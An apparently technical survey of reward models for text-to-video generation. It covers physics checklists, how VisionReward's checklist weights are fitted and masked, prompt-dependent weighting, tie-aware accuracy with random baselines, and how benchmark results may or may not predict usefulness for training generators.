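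Chen and colleagues applied this to 2,433 videos from ten generators. In 25% of them, the event never happened. The share was 5.7% for Seedance 2.5 and 44.5% for LTX-Video-2B. Earlier benchmarks gave all such videos a physics score, usually a high one, because a lamp that nobody touches breaks no physical law. Doing the same here would raise the average physics score of every open-source generator by 0.16 to 0.59 points and put LTX-Video-2B ahead of two generators that attempt the event more often. A physics reward used alone would therefore encourage generators to leave out the event, as in the frozen-clip problem.

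Chen and colleagues count a video as successful only if it scores at least 4 on both text alignment and physics. Seedance 2.5 succeeds on 44.2% of prompts, Veo 3.1 on 36.2% and the best open-source model on 14.9%.

Automatic judges remain poor at the physics part. The table shows how closely their scores correlate with the human labels.

| Judge | Text alignment | Physics |
|---|---|---|
| VideoScore2 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
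| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| VideoPhy-2-AutoEval | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| PhyRubric-Judge | 0.61 | 0.32 |

PhyRubric-Judge is an eight-billion-parameter model trained on 3,600 videos. An AI annotator labelled the videos by going through each checklist and zooming in on important moments at the full frame rate. The judge gets only 16 frames, about three per second, and no checklist, so it has to learn from labels that sometimes depend on events its frames don't show, such as the jumping spoon. The comparison may favour it slightly, because the same AI annotator drafted the test labels, which people then checked.

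### Checking the process as well as the result

A video can also end correctly after an impossible sequence of events. *WorldReasonBench* gives a generator a starting image and an instruction, such as to show what happens when somebody quickly pulls away a tablecloth. A vision-language model then answers questions about what is visible in the resulting video and its details, and about the order of events and their causes.

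The main score combines the accuracy on all questions, $a$, with the accuracy on order and causes, $d$:

$$\text{score} = a^{0.8} \times d^{0.2}$$

For Seedance 2.0, $a$ is 41.2% and $d$ is about 34.6%, which gives a score of 39.8%. For Wan2.2-14B, an open-source model, they are 19.6% and about 11.2%, which gives 17.5%. Relative to its overall accuracy, Wan2.2-14B does worse on order and causes, as do the other open-source models. This lowers the score only mildly, since halving $d$ while $a$ stays the same reduces it by 13%.

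Across eleven sets of videos, the ranking by this score has a correlation of 0.955 with the human ranking, compared with 0.927 for plain accuracy and 0.804 for the judge that compared pairs using eight frames. Answering specific questions worked better than asking which video was better, although the questions were also answered using four frames a second. These correlations measure how well the score ranks whole generators, where errors on individual videos average out. A training reward has to be right about individual videos, and using this score as one would require new questions and expected answers for every training prompt.

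## Combining dimension scores into one preference score

VisionReward answers 64 checklist questions about a video, but choosing the better of two videos takes a single number. Xu and colleagues give each question $i$ a weight $w_i$ and add up the weights of the questions that get a yes:

$$\text{score} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The general name for adding scores with fixed weights is linear scalarisation.

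### Fitting the weights to human choices

The weights come from pairs of outputs for which people chose the better one overall. For each pair, the team subtracts B's answers from A's. The difference $\Delta_i$ is 1 if only A passes question $i$, −1 if only B passes it, and 0 if both get the same answer. Logistic regression then looks for the weights that make the human choices most likely under this formula:

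$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i w_i\Delta_i\Big)$$

The sum is A's score minus B's, so this is the Bradley-Terry model with a very simple score. The network that answers the questions does not change at this stage. Each pair adjusts the weights a little:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \alpha\,(y - \hat{y})\,\Delta_i$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the model's predicted probability that A wins, $y$ is 1 if people chose A and 0 if they chose B, and $\alpha$ is the step size. If all the weights start at zero, $\hat{y}$ is 0.5. Suppose people choose A and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The weight of each question that only A passes rises by 0.05, the weight of each question that only B passes falls by 0.05, and the other weights don't change. A question's weight therefore changes only on pairs where the two answers differ.

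The first version of the VisionReward paper codes the answers as +1 and −1, and the fourth version codes them as 1 and 0. The choice changes the preference probabilities but not which output scores higher, because +1/−1 coding doubles every score difference. If outputs A and B differ only in that A passes a question with a weight of 0.954, A wins with probability 72% under 1/0 coding and 87% under +1/−1 coding.

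The same data should also produce weights half as large under +1/−1 coding, yet both versions list the same image weights. The reported results don't settle which coding the team used. Some average safety scores for images are slightly negative, which is possible only if a "no" counts as −1. The average quality score for images from the generator SDXL is 0.550, but the listed quality weights add up to 0.411, so those results must come from different weights or a different grouping of the questions. The calculations below use 1/0 coding.

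### A worked example

Suppose the two videos of the woman with the cup, A with all three actions and B with the smoother movement, differ on only these questions:

| Question | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the video meet all the requirements in the prompt? | 0.954 | yes | no |
| Is the object's movement completely realistic? | 0.439 | no | yes |
| Are the details very refined? | 0.429 | no | yes |

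A scores 0.954 and B scores 0.439 + 0.429 = 0.868, so A wins narrowly, with a predicted probability of 52%. If B also passes "Is the image quality very stable?", which has a weight of 0.269, and A does not, B's total rises to 1.137 and B wins with a probability of 55%. The network answers this question wrongly more often than correctly, so an error could easily decide the comparison.

### Why some weights come out negative

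A question can get a negative weight when it overlaps with another question, even though a yes is meant to be the better answer to every question. In the video data, the answers to "Is it very clear?" and "Are the details very refined?" have correlations of 0.261 and 0.324 with human preference. A clear video usually has refined details too, so clarity may add little to a score that already includes the details.

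Ordinary linear regression with two standardised questions shows the effect in a simple formula. The weight of the first question is

$$\frac{r_1 - r_{12}\,r_2}{1 - r_{12}^2}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two correlations with preference and $r_{12}$ is the correlation between the answers. If $r_{12}$ were 0.9, clarity would get a weight of (0.261 − 0.292) / 0.19, or −0.16, and refined details would get 0.47. Clarity's weight turns negative as soon as $r_{12}$ exceeds 0.81. Logistic regression has no formula this neat, but it behaves in the same way.

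The negative weight may improve predictions on similar pairs, but a generator trained on the resulting score could raise that score by blurring its videos. Xu and colleagues therefore use an iterative algorithm that updates the weights, sets any negative weights to zero and repeats until the weights barely change. They call this weight masking, which is unrelated to the masks that skip questions about absent hands.

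A weight that the algorithm sets to zero can rise again in a later update, because the other weights change in the meantime. In the two-question example, the weight of refined details would settle at 0.32 once clarity was removed from the sum. In effect, the procedure finds the best-fitting weights among those that are zero or higher. This restriction can't improve the fit to the training pairs and will usually worsen it slightly, but that seems acceptable because it ensures that a "no" never raises the score.

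### What the printed weights reward

Adding up the weights within each dimension gives the most that the dimension can contribute to the score.

| Dimension | Video | Share | Image | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text alignment | 2.348 | 37% | 2.354 | 51% |
| Fidelity | 1.207 | 19% | 0.489 | 11% |
| Preservation of shapes | 0.864 | 14% | – | – |
| Quality | 0.819 | 13% | 0.411 | 9% |
| Stability | 0.421 | 7% | – | – |
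| Physics | 0.394 | 6% | – | – |
| Dynamic | 0.164 | 3% | – | – |
| Composition | 0.060 | 1% | 1.266 | 28% |
| Safety (for images, safety and emotion) | 0 | 0% | 0.078 | 2% |
| Total | 6.277 | | 4.598 | |

For images, the single question about the prompt has more weight than all the others combined. This is surprising, because the 44,000 image pairs used to set the weights come from HPDv2 and ImageReward's data, whose annotators were told to favor attractive or flawless images over faithful ones in most conflicts. Perhaps such conflicts were rare, and the better-looking image usually matched its prompt better too.

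The maximum also overstates how much prompt match matters between two typical images. VQAScore answers this question with a probability, and if that probability enters the sum unrounded, two images with 0.8 and 0.7 differ by only 0.24 points. "Is the image not empty?" has the second-largest image weight, 0.583, but few images are empty, so the question rarely separates two of them. A question's influence depends on how much its answers vary as well as on its weight.

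In the video table, 35 of the 64 questions have a weight of exactly zero. They include entire groups:

| Video questions | Correlation with preference | Likely reason for the zero |
|---|---|---|
| Safety (4) | 0.000 for all four | The answers never differed |
| Clarity (4) | 0.226 to 0.290 | Other questions supply the same information |
| Object motion (4) | −0.079 to −0.009 | More movement was not better on average |
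| Compliance with physical law (3) | 0.231 to 0.254 | Overlap with questions such as realistic movement |

Four correlations of exactly 0.000 would be unlikely if the answers varied, so the network probably gave every video in these pairs the same answer. If so, the regression could not learn from these answers, and the zeros don't show whether people mind harmful videos. But a violent video still loses no points for being violent, and the same zeros apply when the team selects pairs for training a generator.

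People preferred clear videos, but the regression could predict their choices without using clarity. If training then produced videos with refined details but poor clarity, a combination that was unusual in the original data, the score would not reflect the poor clarity.

The physical-world question, the only physics question with a nonzero weight, is worth 0.394 points. That is more than the 0.252-point gap between meeting most of the prompt and meeting some of it. If the prompt asks for a dragon, a video that shows only the landscape can therefore beat one that meets most but not all of the prompt, as long as the landscape video still meets some of it.

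Masking removes negative weights, but it doesn't ensure that the remaining positive weights make sense. The question "Is the camera motion highly dynamic?" has a weight of 0.112 although its correlation with preference is −0.054. A video also gets 0.145 points for containing any letters, and only another 0.058 if they are all correct, so adding a misspelled caption would raise the score of a video that needed no text. A mask like the one for hands in images would solve this.

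### How many pairs the weights need

A regression with a few dozen weights needs far less data than the network that answers the questions. Xu and colleagues fitted the image weights on samples of different sizes and measured preference accuracy on the HPDv2 test:

| Training pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100 | 76.5% |
| 200 | 77.6% |
| 500 | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 80.6% |
| 2,000 | 80.9% |
| 4,000 | 81.3% |
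| 16,000 | 81.3% |

Accuracy hardly changes after the first thousand pairs. In the ablation on the number of questions, accuracy rose as the team added more. This is compatible with the regression giving many questions zero weight, because a longer list offers more candidates to choose from, even if the regression uses fewer than half of them.

The video weights come from only 1,795 pairs. Judging by the image results, that may be enough for good accuracy, but it is not enough to estimate each weight precisely. For a question whose answers differ in a fifth of the pairs, the standard error of the weight is at least about 0.11, and overlap between questions makes it larger. Ten of the 29 positive video weights are smaller than this. The gap between A and B in the worked example is also smaller, at 0.086, so another sample of pairs could easily have put B first. With the 44,000 pairs used for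 images, the same standard error is about 0.02.

### Equal weights and hand-set weights

Developers can also skip the regression and weight the scores equally. VideoReward averages its three normalised scores, and *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* gives a weight of 1 to each of its scores for overall preference, requested content and constraints. The team did not tune these weights and found that they worked consistently with two preference models and two generators. Without normalisation, a score that typically varies by 2 points between outputs would have about twenty times the influence of one that varies by 0.1.

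In *WorldReasonBench*, Wu and colleagues set the weights by hand, at 0.4 for reasoning, 0.3 for consistency over time and 0.3 for aesthetics. They then applied 231 combinations of weights to an AI judge's ratings and compared each resulting ranking of eleven generators with the human ranking.

| Reasoning | Consistency | Aesthetics | Correlation with the human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.973 |
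| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.973 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.982 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.982 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.809 |
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 1.000 |

About two-thirds of the combinations reached 0.95 or more. The team correctly concludes that its ranking is stable, but the test can barely distinguish good weights from bad ones. Even though the benchmark is about reasoning, aesthetics alone does slightly better than all three dimensions together. The strong generators are probably better at nearly everything, so almost any combination ranks them highest. The perfect result in the last row means very little because it is the best of 231 attempts on only eleven generators.

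The human ranking also depends on the weights. Annotators rated each video on the three dimensions, and the team used the same weights (0.4, 0.3 and 0.3) to turn those ratings into preferences. Annotators didn't have to say which video was better overall, so the results can't show how people weigh reasoning against beauty.

The choice of weights matters more for comparing individual videos than for ranking generators. Suppose one video gets 5 for reasoning and 3 for each of the other dimensions, and another gets 3 for reasoning and 4 for each of the others. Equal weights give both 3.67, but the hand-set weights give the first 3.8 and the second 3.6. Training a generator with a reward involves thousands of such comparisons, and these differences don't average out as they do in a ranking of generators.

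### Weights that change with the prompt

Fixed weights are hardest to defend for the amount of movement, since the right amount depends on the prompt. In *Inference-Time Text-to-Video Alignment with Diffusion Latent Beam Search*, Oshima, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) combined six automatic measures of video quality, including smoothness, dynamic degree and aesthetics. They searched for the weighted sum that correlated best with ratings from the AI model Gemini, and found that the best weights depended strongly on how much movement the prompts described. Because they treated Gemini's ratings as correct, the weights reproduce its errors in judging motion.

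Instead of sorting prompts into groups, a network can calculate new weights for every input. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MJ-VIDEO*, argue that coherence matters more in sports videos and safety more in cartoons. Their reward model scores 28 criteria under five aspects: alignment, safety, fineness, coherence and consistency, and bias and fairness. A small gating network produces five aspect weights $a_i$, which are never negative and add up to one, and the overall score is

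$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{5} a_i \sum_{t \in U_i} C_t$$

where $U_i$ is the set of criteria under aspect $i$ and $C_t$ is the score for criterion $t$, already scaled by a second gate within the aspect. The team trains the model first on ratings of the criteria, then on preferences for each aspect, and finally on overall preferences as well.

The gate's input includes the video as well as the prompt, so two videos for the same prompt can get different weights, and the worse one can score higher. Suppose video A scores 0.9 on alignment and 0.5 on safety, and video B scores 0.8 and 0.4. If the gate gives A weights of 0.2 and 0.8, A's total is 0.58. If it gives B weights of 0.8 and 0.2, B's total is 0.72. B scores higher overall although it is worse on both aspects, which can't happen with fixed, non-negative weights. A gate that received only the prompt would avoid this problem because both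 videos would get the same weights.

Tong and colleagues report a 17.58% improvement over existing video reward models in overall preference judgements on their own test set. This result doesn't isolate the benefit of variable weights, because it compares whole systems and the 4,336 training pairs come from the same collection as the test set.

Other models change the criteria as well. The model in *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (2026) starts with alignment, visual quality and aesthetics, then adds criteria to suit the prompt. For "a child healing a wounded kirin", it also checks whether the subjects are complete and the style is coherent. It beats an earlier model with a fixed checklist by 3.2 points on the benchmark MMRB2 and by 2.2 points on GenAI-Bench's videos. The gains are modest and may come partly from other differences between the two models.

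*DyCoRM* (2026) uses two separate steps. Its model first infers the relevant criterion from the prompt and the images, then predicts which image people would prefer under that criterion. This makes the basis of the judgement visible, but an error in the first step leads to a confident prediction based on the wrong criterion.

People also differ in what they care about, and prompt-dependent weights don't account for that. Suppose half of all users care only about text alignment, with a weight of 2, and the other half care only about motion, also with a weight of 2. If A is one point better on alignment and B is one point better on motion, each user has an 88% chance of choosing the one that is better on the dimension they care about. A single set of weights fitted to all users predicts a 50% chance for each option, which matches the group's overall split but doesn't help predict any one user's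 choice. This is a reason to let users set the weights themselves when they generate.

### How far a weighted sum is interpretable

zai-org's model card for *VisionReward-Video* describes the weighted sum as interpretable. It is interpretable in the sense that anyone can break a score down into the answers that produced it, which isn't possible for PickScore or for VideoReward's separate scores.

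The video table doesn't support reading the weights as a measure of what people care about. "Is the lighting perfectly accurate?" has the highest correlation with preference of all 64 questions, at 0.346, and a weight of 0.163. The question about meeting all the requirements has a slightly lower correlation, 0.315, but nearly six times the weight. "Are the details relatively refined?" has the third-highest correlation, 0.331, but a weight of zero, evidently because its share of the weight went to the neighbouring question about very refined details.

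The weights also don't predict what would happen if a developer fixed one fault, because the regression only uses differences that occurred together in the training pairs. Videos with very refined details may have won partly because they came from a better generator whose videos also had fewer faults outside the checklist. Sharpening the details of a bad video would still add 0.429 to its score, even if people liked it no better.

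To find out how much a dimension matters for prediction, a developer could remove all of its questions, refit the weights and measure the loss of accuracy. This avoids the arbitrary split of weight between neighbouring questions. Repeating the fit on random halves of the pairs would show which weights are stable enough to interpret.

The sum also assumes that good points can always make up for bad ones. A video that completely fails its prompt but passes every other question gets 3.929 points. One that meets the whole prompt gets 2.348 points for doing so, and loses if it earns less than 1.581 of the 3.929 points available elsewhere. A rough video of the woman drinking from her cup could therefore lose to a beautiful video of a harbour, though most people who asked for the woman would presumably prefer the rough video. Fixed weights can put the prompt first only if prompt match outweighs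 everything else combined. A rule can do this directly by capping the total score of a video that fails its prompt, as *PhyRubric* caps the physics score after a serious failure.

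## Testing a reward model against human choices

A reward model's combined score must match human preferences on videos that were not in its training data. The usual test takes pairs of outputs for the same prompt and counts how often the model gives the higher score to the output people preferred. The result depends heavily on which videos are paired and how the tester handles ties.

### Setting up the test

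The test prompts must be new to the model. Liu and colleagues set aside 13,000 of their labelled comparisons for validation, all with prompts that don't appear in the training set. Splitting the pairs at random could put the same video in both sets, because each video usually appears in several pairs. The test videos should also come from generators about as good as the one the developer wants to train.

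If people judged each dimension separately, their labels for a dimension should be compared with the model's score for that same dimension. *Think, then Score* (2026), a paper on a video reward model called DeScore, does this only where it can. It compares text-alignment labels with the alignment scores of VideoReward and VideoScore2, but uses overall scores for most other models. Liu and colleagues compared VisionReward's single final score with the labels for visual quality, motion quality and text alignment. This tests whether the final score predicts each dimension, but barely tests VisionReward's own scores for quality or stability.

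### Counting ties

Accuracy without ties leaves out every pair that people called a tie, so random scores get 50%. Accuracy with ties keeps all the pairs and allows three answers. Two continuous scores are almost never exactly equal, so the tester needs a threshold below which a difference counts as a tie. Here is an invented example with six pairs:

| A's score minus B's | People chose | Threshold 0 | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 1.0 |
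|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1.6 | A | right | right | right |
| +0.9 | tie | wrong | wrong | right |
| +0.5 | A | right | right | wrong |
| −0.2 | tie | wrong | right | right |
| −0.7 | B | right | right | wrong |
| −1.1 | A | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Total right | | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

Without ties, the model is right on three of four pairs, or 75%. To measure accuracy with ties, Liu and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both use a method by Daniel Deutsch and others. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the method tries every threshold and reports the highest accuracy, which here is 67%. Choosing the threshold on the test labels inflates every model's accuracy, but the effect should be small with thousands of pairs and only one threshold to choose.

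The random baseline is no longer 50%. Suppose people call a share $t$ of the pairs ties, and the threshold makes a model with random scores call a share $q$ of them ties. Its expected accuracy is

$$qt + (1-q)\,\frac{1-t}{2}$$

This is linear in $q$, so the best threshold is always at one end. The baseline is therefore the larger of $t$, from calling everything a tie, and $(1-t)/2$, from calling nothing a tie. The VideoReward paper gives the baseline as the larger of one half and $t$, but four of the five random results in its own table are below 50%. The tie shares below are estimates derived from the published accuracies.

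| Labels | Share of ties | Random baseline with ties |
|---|---|---|
| GenAI-Bench, overall | about 34% | 33.7% |
| VideoGen-RewardBench, overall | about 17% | 41.9% |
| VideoGen-RewardBench, text alignment | about 26% | 37.3% |
| VideoGen-RewardBench, visual quality | about 47% | 47.4% |
| VideoGen-RewardBench, motion quality | about 59% | 59.1% |

An accuracy of 59% is therefore respectable for overall quality and worthless for motion quality.

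He and colleagues instead use a fixed threshold, treating any difference below 5% of the model's score range as a tie. Under this rule, VideoReward gets 59.7% on VideoGen-RewardBench, close to the 61.3% that Liu and colleagues report, but VideoScore-v1.1 gets only 16.8%. That is almost exactly the share of ties in the benchmark, so VideoScore-v1.1's scores were evidently close enough together for the rule to count nearly every pair as a tie. A fixed threshold therefore hides whether a model with a narrow spread of scores can still rank videos correctly.

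### Four benchmarks and their makers

| Benchmark | Makers | Videos | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI-Bench | Dongfu Jiang and others, most of whom also worked on VideoScore | 2–2.5 seconds, 10 mostly early generators | 1,891 pairs, overall choice only |
| MonetBench (video part) | The VisionReward team | 6 seconds, 3 open generators | 1,000 pairs, overall choice only |
| VideoGen-RewardBench | The VideoReward team, mostly at Kuaishou, which makes Kling | 4–6 seconds, 12 generators from after Sora's announcement | 26,457 pairs, overall and on three dimensions |
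| VideoScore-Bench-v2 | The VideoScore2 team | 1–6 seconds, over 20 generators | 500 videos, rated 1–5 on three dimensions |

MonetBench's labels are averages of its annotators' scores on a five-point scale, where 3 meant no preference. For VideoGen-RewardBench, Liu and colleagues hired annotators to compare videos from VideoGen-Eval, a collection published by another group. The labels, unlike the videos, are therefore not independent of the VideoReward team.

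### Older clips and newer ones

Liu and colleagues tested three multi-dimensional models on GenAI-Bench and VideoGen-RewardBench. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent, first with ties and then without.

| Reward model | GenAI-Bench | VideoGen-RewardBench, overall | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 33.7 / 49.8 | 41.9 / 50.3 | 47.4 / 49.9 | 59.1 / 49.6 | 37.3 / 50.4 |
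| VideoScore | 49.0 / 71.7 | 41.8 / 50.2 | 47.4 / 47.7 | 59.1 / 51.1 | 37.2 / 50.3 |
| VisionReward | 51.6 / 72.4 | 56.8 / 67.6 | 47.4 / 59.0 | 59.0 / 61.0 | 46.6 / 61.2 |
| VideoReward | 49.4 / 72.9 | 61.3 / 73.6 | 59.7 / 75.7 | 66.0 / 74.7 | 53.8 / 72.2 |

On GenAI-Bench's older clips, the three models score about the same. Only about 1,250 of the benchmark's pairs have a winner, so each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Test settings matter just as much, since Xu and colleagues measured 74.4% for VisionReward on the same benchmark, two points more than Liu and colleagues did. VideoReward's 72.9% comes from its text-alignment score alone.

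On the newer clips, VideoScore drops 21 points to chance and VisionReward drops about 5, while VideoReward does not drop. The age of VideoScore's training data is the most likely explanation, as Liu and colleagues argue, because harder pairs alone would not cause so large a drop in VideoScore and none in VideoReward. But VideoReward also benefited from training on labels that the same team collected for the same three dimensions.

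When ties count, VisionReward only matches the random baseline on visual and motion quality, and no threshold did better than calling every pair a tie. Without ties, it gets 59% and 61%, so its score contains some information about both qualities, but not enough to identify the pairs people would find equal. The comparison also puts VisionReward at a disadvantage on motion quality, because its total score was used as the measure, and text alignment makes up more than a third of the maximum total.

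### VideoScore2 at home and elsewhere

VideoScore-Bench-v2 measures how well a model reproduces human ratings. VideoScore2 matches the human score exactly 44.4% of the time and comes within one point 90.8% of the time. The figures for the next best model, VideoScore-v1.1, are 38.4% and 86.8%. VideoReward matches exactly only 26.2% of the time, but its scores have a correlation of 0.47 with the human scores, higher than VisionReward's 0.43. Bradley-Terry scores are not tied to a scale from 1 to 5, so an exact-match test penalises them even when they rank the videos well.

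He and colleagues also ran four outside tests. The first two used pairs, including ties under the 5% rule, and the other two used ratings. All figures are percentages.

| Reward model | VideoGen-RewardBench | T2VQA-DB | MJ-Bench-Video | VideoPhy2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoScore2 | 51.5 | 50.6 | 65.8 | 33.6 | 50.4 |
| VideoReward | 59.7 | 36.2 | 51.8 | 31.3 | 44.7 |
| VisionReward | 54.3 | 37.6 | 56.9 | 22.6 | 42.9 |
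| VideoScore-v1.1 | 16.8 | 39.2 | 71.6 | 28.0 | 38.9 |

VideoScore2 has the highest average, but that average combines tests of choosing between videos with tests of matching a rating, and the tests have different chance levels. On VideoGen-RewardBench, VideoScore2 scores lower than even Q-Insight, an image model that gets 54.1% from single frames. The average is therefore weak evidence in favour of using VideoScore2 to choose between two recent videos.

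### Standings in late 2026

No reward model ranks first on every benchmark. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that two versions of UnifiedReward now lead on VideoGen-RewardBench, with VideoReward third of nine. One of the two, UnifiedReward-Flex, is the model that adds criteria to suit each prompt.

General vision-language models have become competitive judges. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o was right on 48.3% of MonetBench's video pairs, which is no better than guessing. Wu and colleagues tested newer models on WorldRewardBench, which has about 6,000 pairs from eleven generators, including Sora 2 and Veo 3.1. The models compared the two videos in each pair directly.

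| Judge | With ties | Without ties |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, with reasoning | 67.1% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, with reasoning | 67.7% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.0% | 71.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 54.4% | 63.0% |

These models had no training specifically in predicting preferences, and the best one is small enough to run on a single graphics card. Wu and colleagues didn't test VideoReward or any other dedicated reward model on these pairs, so the results don't show which kind of model is better. All the judge models did worst on videos where text or data had to stay correct, matching human choices 58% to 66% of the time with ties excluded.

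The fine-tuned model from *FIRM-Video* also beats general models on the paper's own test, with an average error of 0.78 points against 1.05 for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, 1.08 for GPT-5 and 1.16 for Gemini-3.1-Pro. But on each of three dimensions, a general model correlates better with the human ranking: GPT-5 on instruction following (0.74 against 0.69), Gemini-3.1-Pro narrowly on world coherence (0.54 against 0.53) and Doubao on picture quality (0.55 against 0.51). Fine-tuning seems to have helped the model match the human raters' strictness more than it helped it outdo the best general models at telling good videos from bad. Differences in strictness cancel out when a developer uses one model to compare outputs for the same prompt.

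### Pairs that differ in one known way

*IsoVRBench* avoids human labels by deliberately making one video in each pair worse. Li and colleagues start with a video from the generator Wan2.2 and change one thing. They make some of the worse videos from the original's frames, either by cutting the clip into six segments and shuffling them or by keeping only 8 to 12 frames and holding each one. They generate others from scratch, with one attribute of the prompt changed or with 8 denoising steps instead of 50. A third group comes from a smaller generator. The benchmark has 1,000 pairs for each of eight types of change. On a sample of 360 pairs, people agreed with the intended answer 96% of the time. The table gives accuracy in per cent for all eight types together and for three of them, counting ties as wrong.

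| Judge | All eight | Shuffled segments | Held frames | Smaller generator (5B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | 73.3 | 60.8 | 71.6 | 77.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.1 | 58.9 | 64.7 | 85.5 |
| PickScore | 69.7 | 45.0 | 54.2 | 89.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.3 | 57.1 | 60.8 | 82.6 |
| UnifiedReward-Flex | 68.4 | 47.7 | 49.5 | 88.2 |
| VisionReward | 58.0 | 27.7 | 31.7 | 86.3 |
| VideoScore2 | 47.9 | 38.2 | 35.9 | 61.0 |
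| People | 96.4 | 100 | 93 | 98 |

PickScore, an image model from 2023, is the best at identifying the smaller generator. It ignores the order of frames, so its 45% on shuffled clips is unsurprising. Most models trained on video do little better, which is more worrying. Giving them more frames barely improves their results on shuffled clips, except for VideoReward, which reaches 66.1%.

Counting ties as wrong lowers the accuracy of VisionReward and VideoScore2, which gave equal scores in 21% and 27% of pairs, respectively. When VisionReward's scores differed, they matched the human choice about 73% of the time, roughly level with VideoReward. Ties are still a weakness for training, because equal rewards give the generator nothing to learn from.

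VideoReward's 71.6% on held frames seems to contradict the earlier test on edited videos, where its motion score was higher for stuttering and frozen copies. The copies in this test keep far fewer frames, so they jump much more visibly. VideoReward may penalise large jumps but still reward stillness, which would be consistent with both results.

### The home advantage

Again and again, a model does best on the benchmark that its own makers built.

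| Benchmark and measure | Makers' model | Best other model in the same comparison |
|---|---|---|
| MonetBench video, without ties | VisionReward, 72.1% | HPSv2, 62.5% |
| VideoGen-RewardBench, without ties | VideoReward, 73.6% | VisionReward, 67.6% |
| VideoScore-Bench-v2, exact match | VideoScore2, 44.4% | VideoScore-v1.1, 38.4% |
| VideoPhy2, exact match | VideoPhy2-AutoEval, 37.6% | VideoScore2, 33.6% |
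| FIRM-Video's test, average error | FIRM-Video-8B, 0.78 | Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, 1.05 |

A reward model can do better on its own team's benchmark without any bad faith, because the training and test labels usually follow the same guidelines and the videos often come from the same generators. A model that has learned one team's idea of "visual quality" will agree with that team's annotators more than with others. When choosing which version of their model to keep, He and colleagues also used VideoScore-Bench-v2, which probably raises the model's score on that benchmark a little.

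A reward model's result on another group's benchmark is therefore better evidence than its result on its developers' own. VideoReward has the best record among the dedicated models by that standard, since it comes first on *IsoVRBench*, which Meta and the University of Washington built almost two years after VideoReward's training data. VisionReward's 67.6% on VideoGen-RewardBench is also better evidence than its 72.1% on MonetBench.

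### Whether accuracy predicts usefulness in training

Most benchmark pairs come from two different generators, and people usually prefer the better generator's video. Li and colleagues found that a predictor that knows only which generators made the two videos, and receives no video at all, can outperform most current reward models on such benchmarks. On GenAI-Bench, the generators' identities alone predicted 74.1% of the labels. (They credit GenAI-Bench to a different team, so this may be another test of the same name.)

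During training, all the outputs for a prompt come from the same generator, so a reward model can't rank them by how good their generators are. It could therefore score very well on these benchmarks and still be nearly useless as a training signal. Across nine reward models, the rankings on existing benchmarks did not correlate significantly with the ranking on shuffled clips, although nine models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

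Picking the best of several outputs from one generator is a more relevant test. *FIRM-Video* does this with eight videos per prompt and measures the winners with VBench, a set of automatic metrics:

| Generator | Random choice | Chosen by VideoScore2 | Chosen by untuned Qwen3-VL-8B | Chosen by FIRM-Video-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaVie | 79.4 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 80.7 |
| CogVideoX-2B | 78.6 | 78.7 | 78.5 | 79.7 |
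| Wan2.1-1.3B | 80.4 | 81.6 | 81.4 | 82.4 |

VideoScore2 improves on random choice for all three generators despite its poor result on VideoGen-RewardBench, so a model with low accuracy on that benchmark can still be useful. The gains are small, however, and were measured with automatic metrics. The team hasn't yet used VideoScore2 to train a generator.

Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. In *RewardVerse*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe reward models whose scores cluster near the top of the scale, which leaves reinforcement learning with almost no signal. They had Qwen2.5-VL-7B score 240 videos from 1 to 5. The standard deviation of the scores was 0.26 when the model gave an overall score directly, and 0.47 when it first received a list of criteria. Many versions of GRPO divide each advantage by the group's standard deviation, which restores the scale but also magnifies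 any noise in the scores.

Accuracy also depends on how the model judges the videos. On WorldRewardBench, Qwen3.5-27B was right on 73.1% of decisive pairs when it compared the videos directly, but only 67.6% when it scored each one separately. Direct comparison is fine for building preference pairs, but GRPO needs a score for every output, so the lower figure applies.

Very few experiments go on to compare generators trained with different reward models. Xu and colleagues trained CogVideoX-2B with VideoScore and with VisionReward, which in their tests were only 3 points apart on GenAI-Bench but 17 points apart on MonetBench. On VBench's test of prompts with several objects, the original generator scored 68.4, the version trained with VideoScore 68.7 and the one trained with VisionReward 71.5. The MonetBench gap better predicted this result, perhaps because MonetBench includes videos from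 the CogVideoX family. But the training pairs chosen with VisionReward also had to pass a stricter filter, which could account for some of the difference.

In a cleaner comparison, Li and colleagues trained a new reward model from the same base network as VideoReward, using 160,000 of their artificial pairs and no human labels. It was 3.8 points more accurate than VideoReward on VBench-2.0, and people preferred the videos from the generator trained with it. When they continued training VideoReward on the artificial pairs, its accuracy on VBench-2.0 rose from 56.3% to 63.5%, and the generator trained with it scored 51.5 on VBench-2.0 instead of 49.0. In both cases, higher accuracy went with a better generator. However, the second case used VBench-2.0 to measure both the reward model and the generator, so some of that agreement is to be expected.

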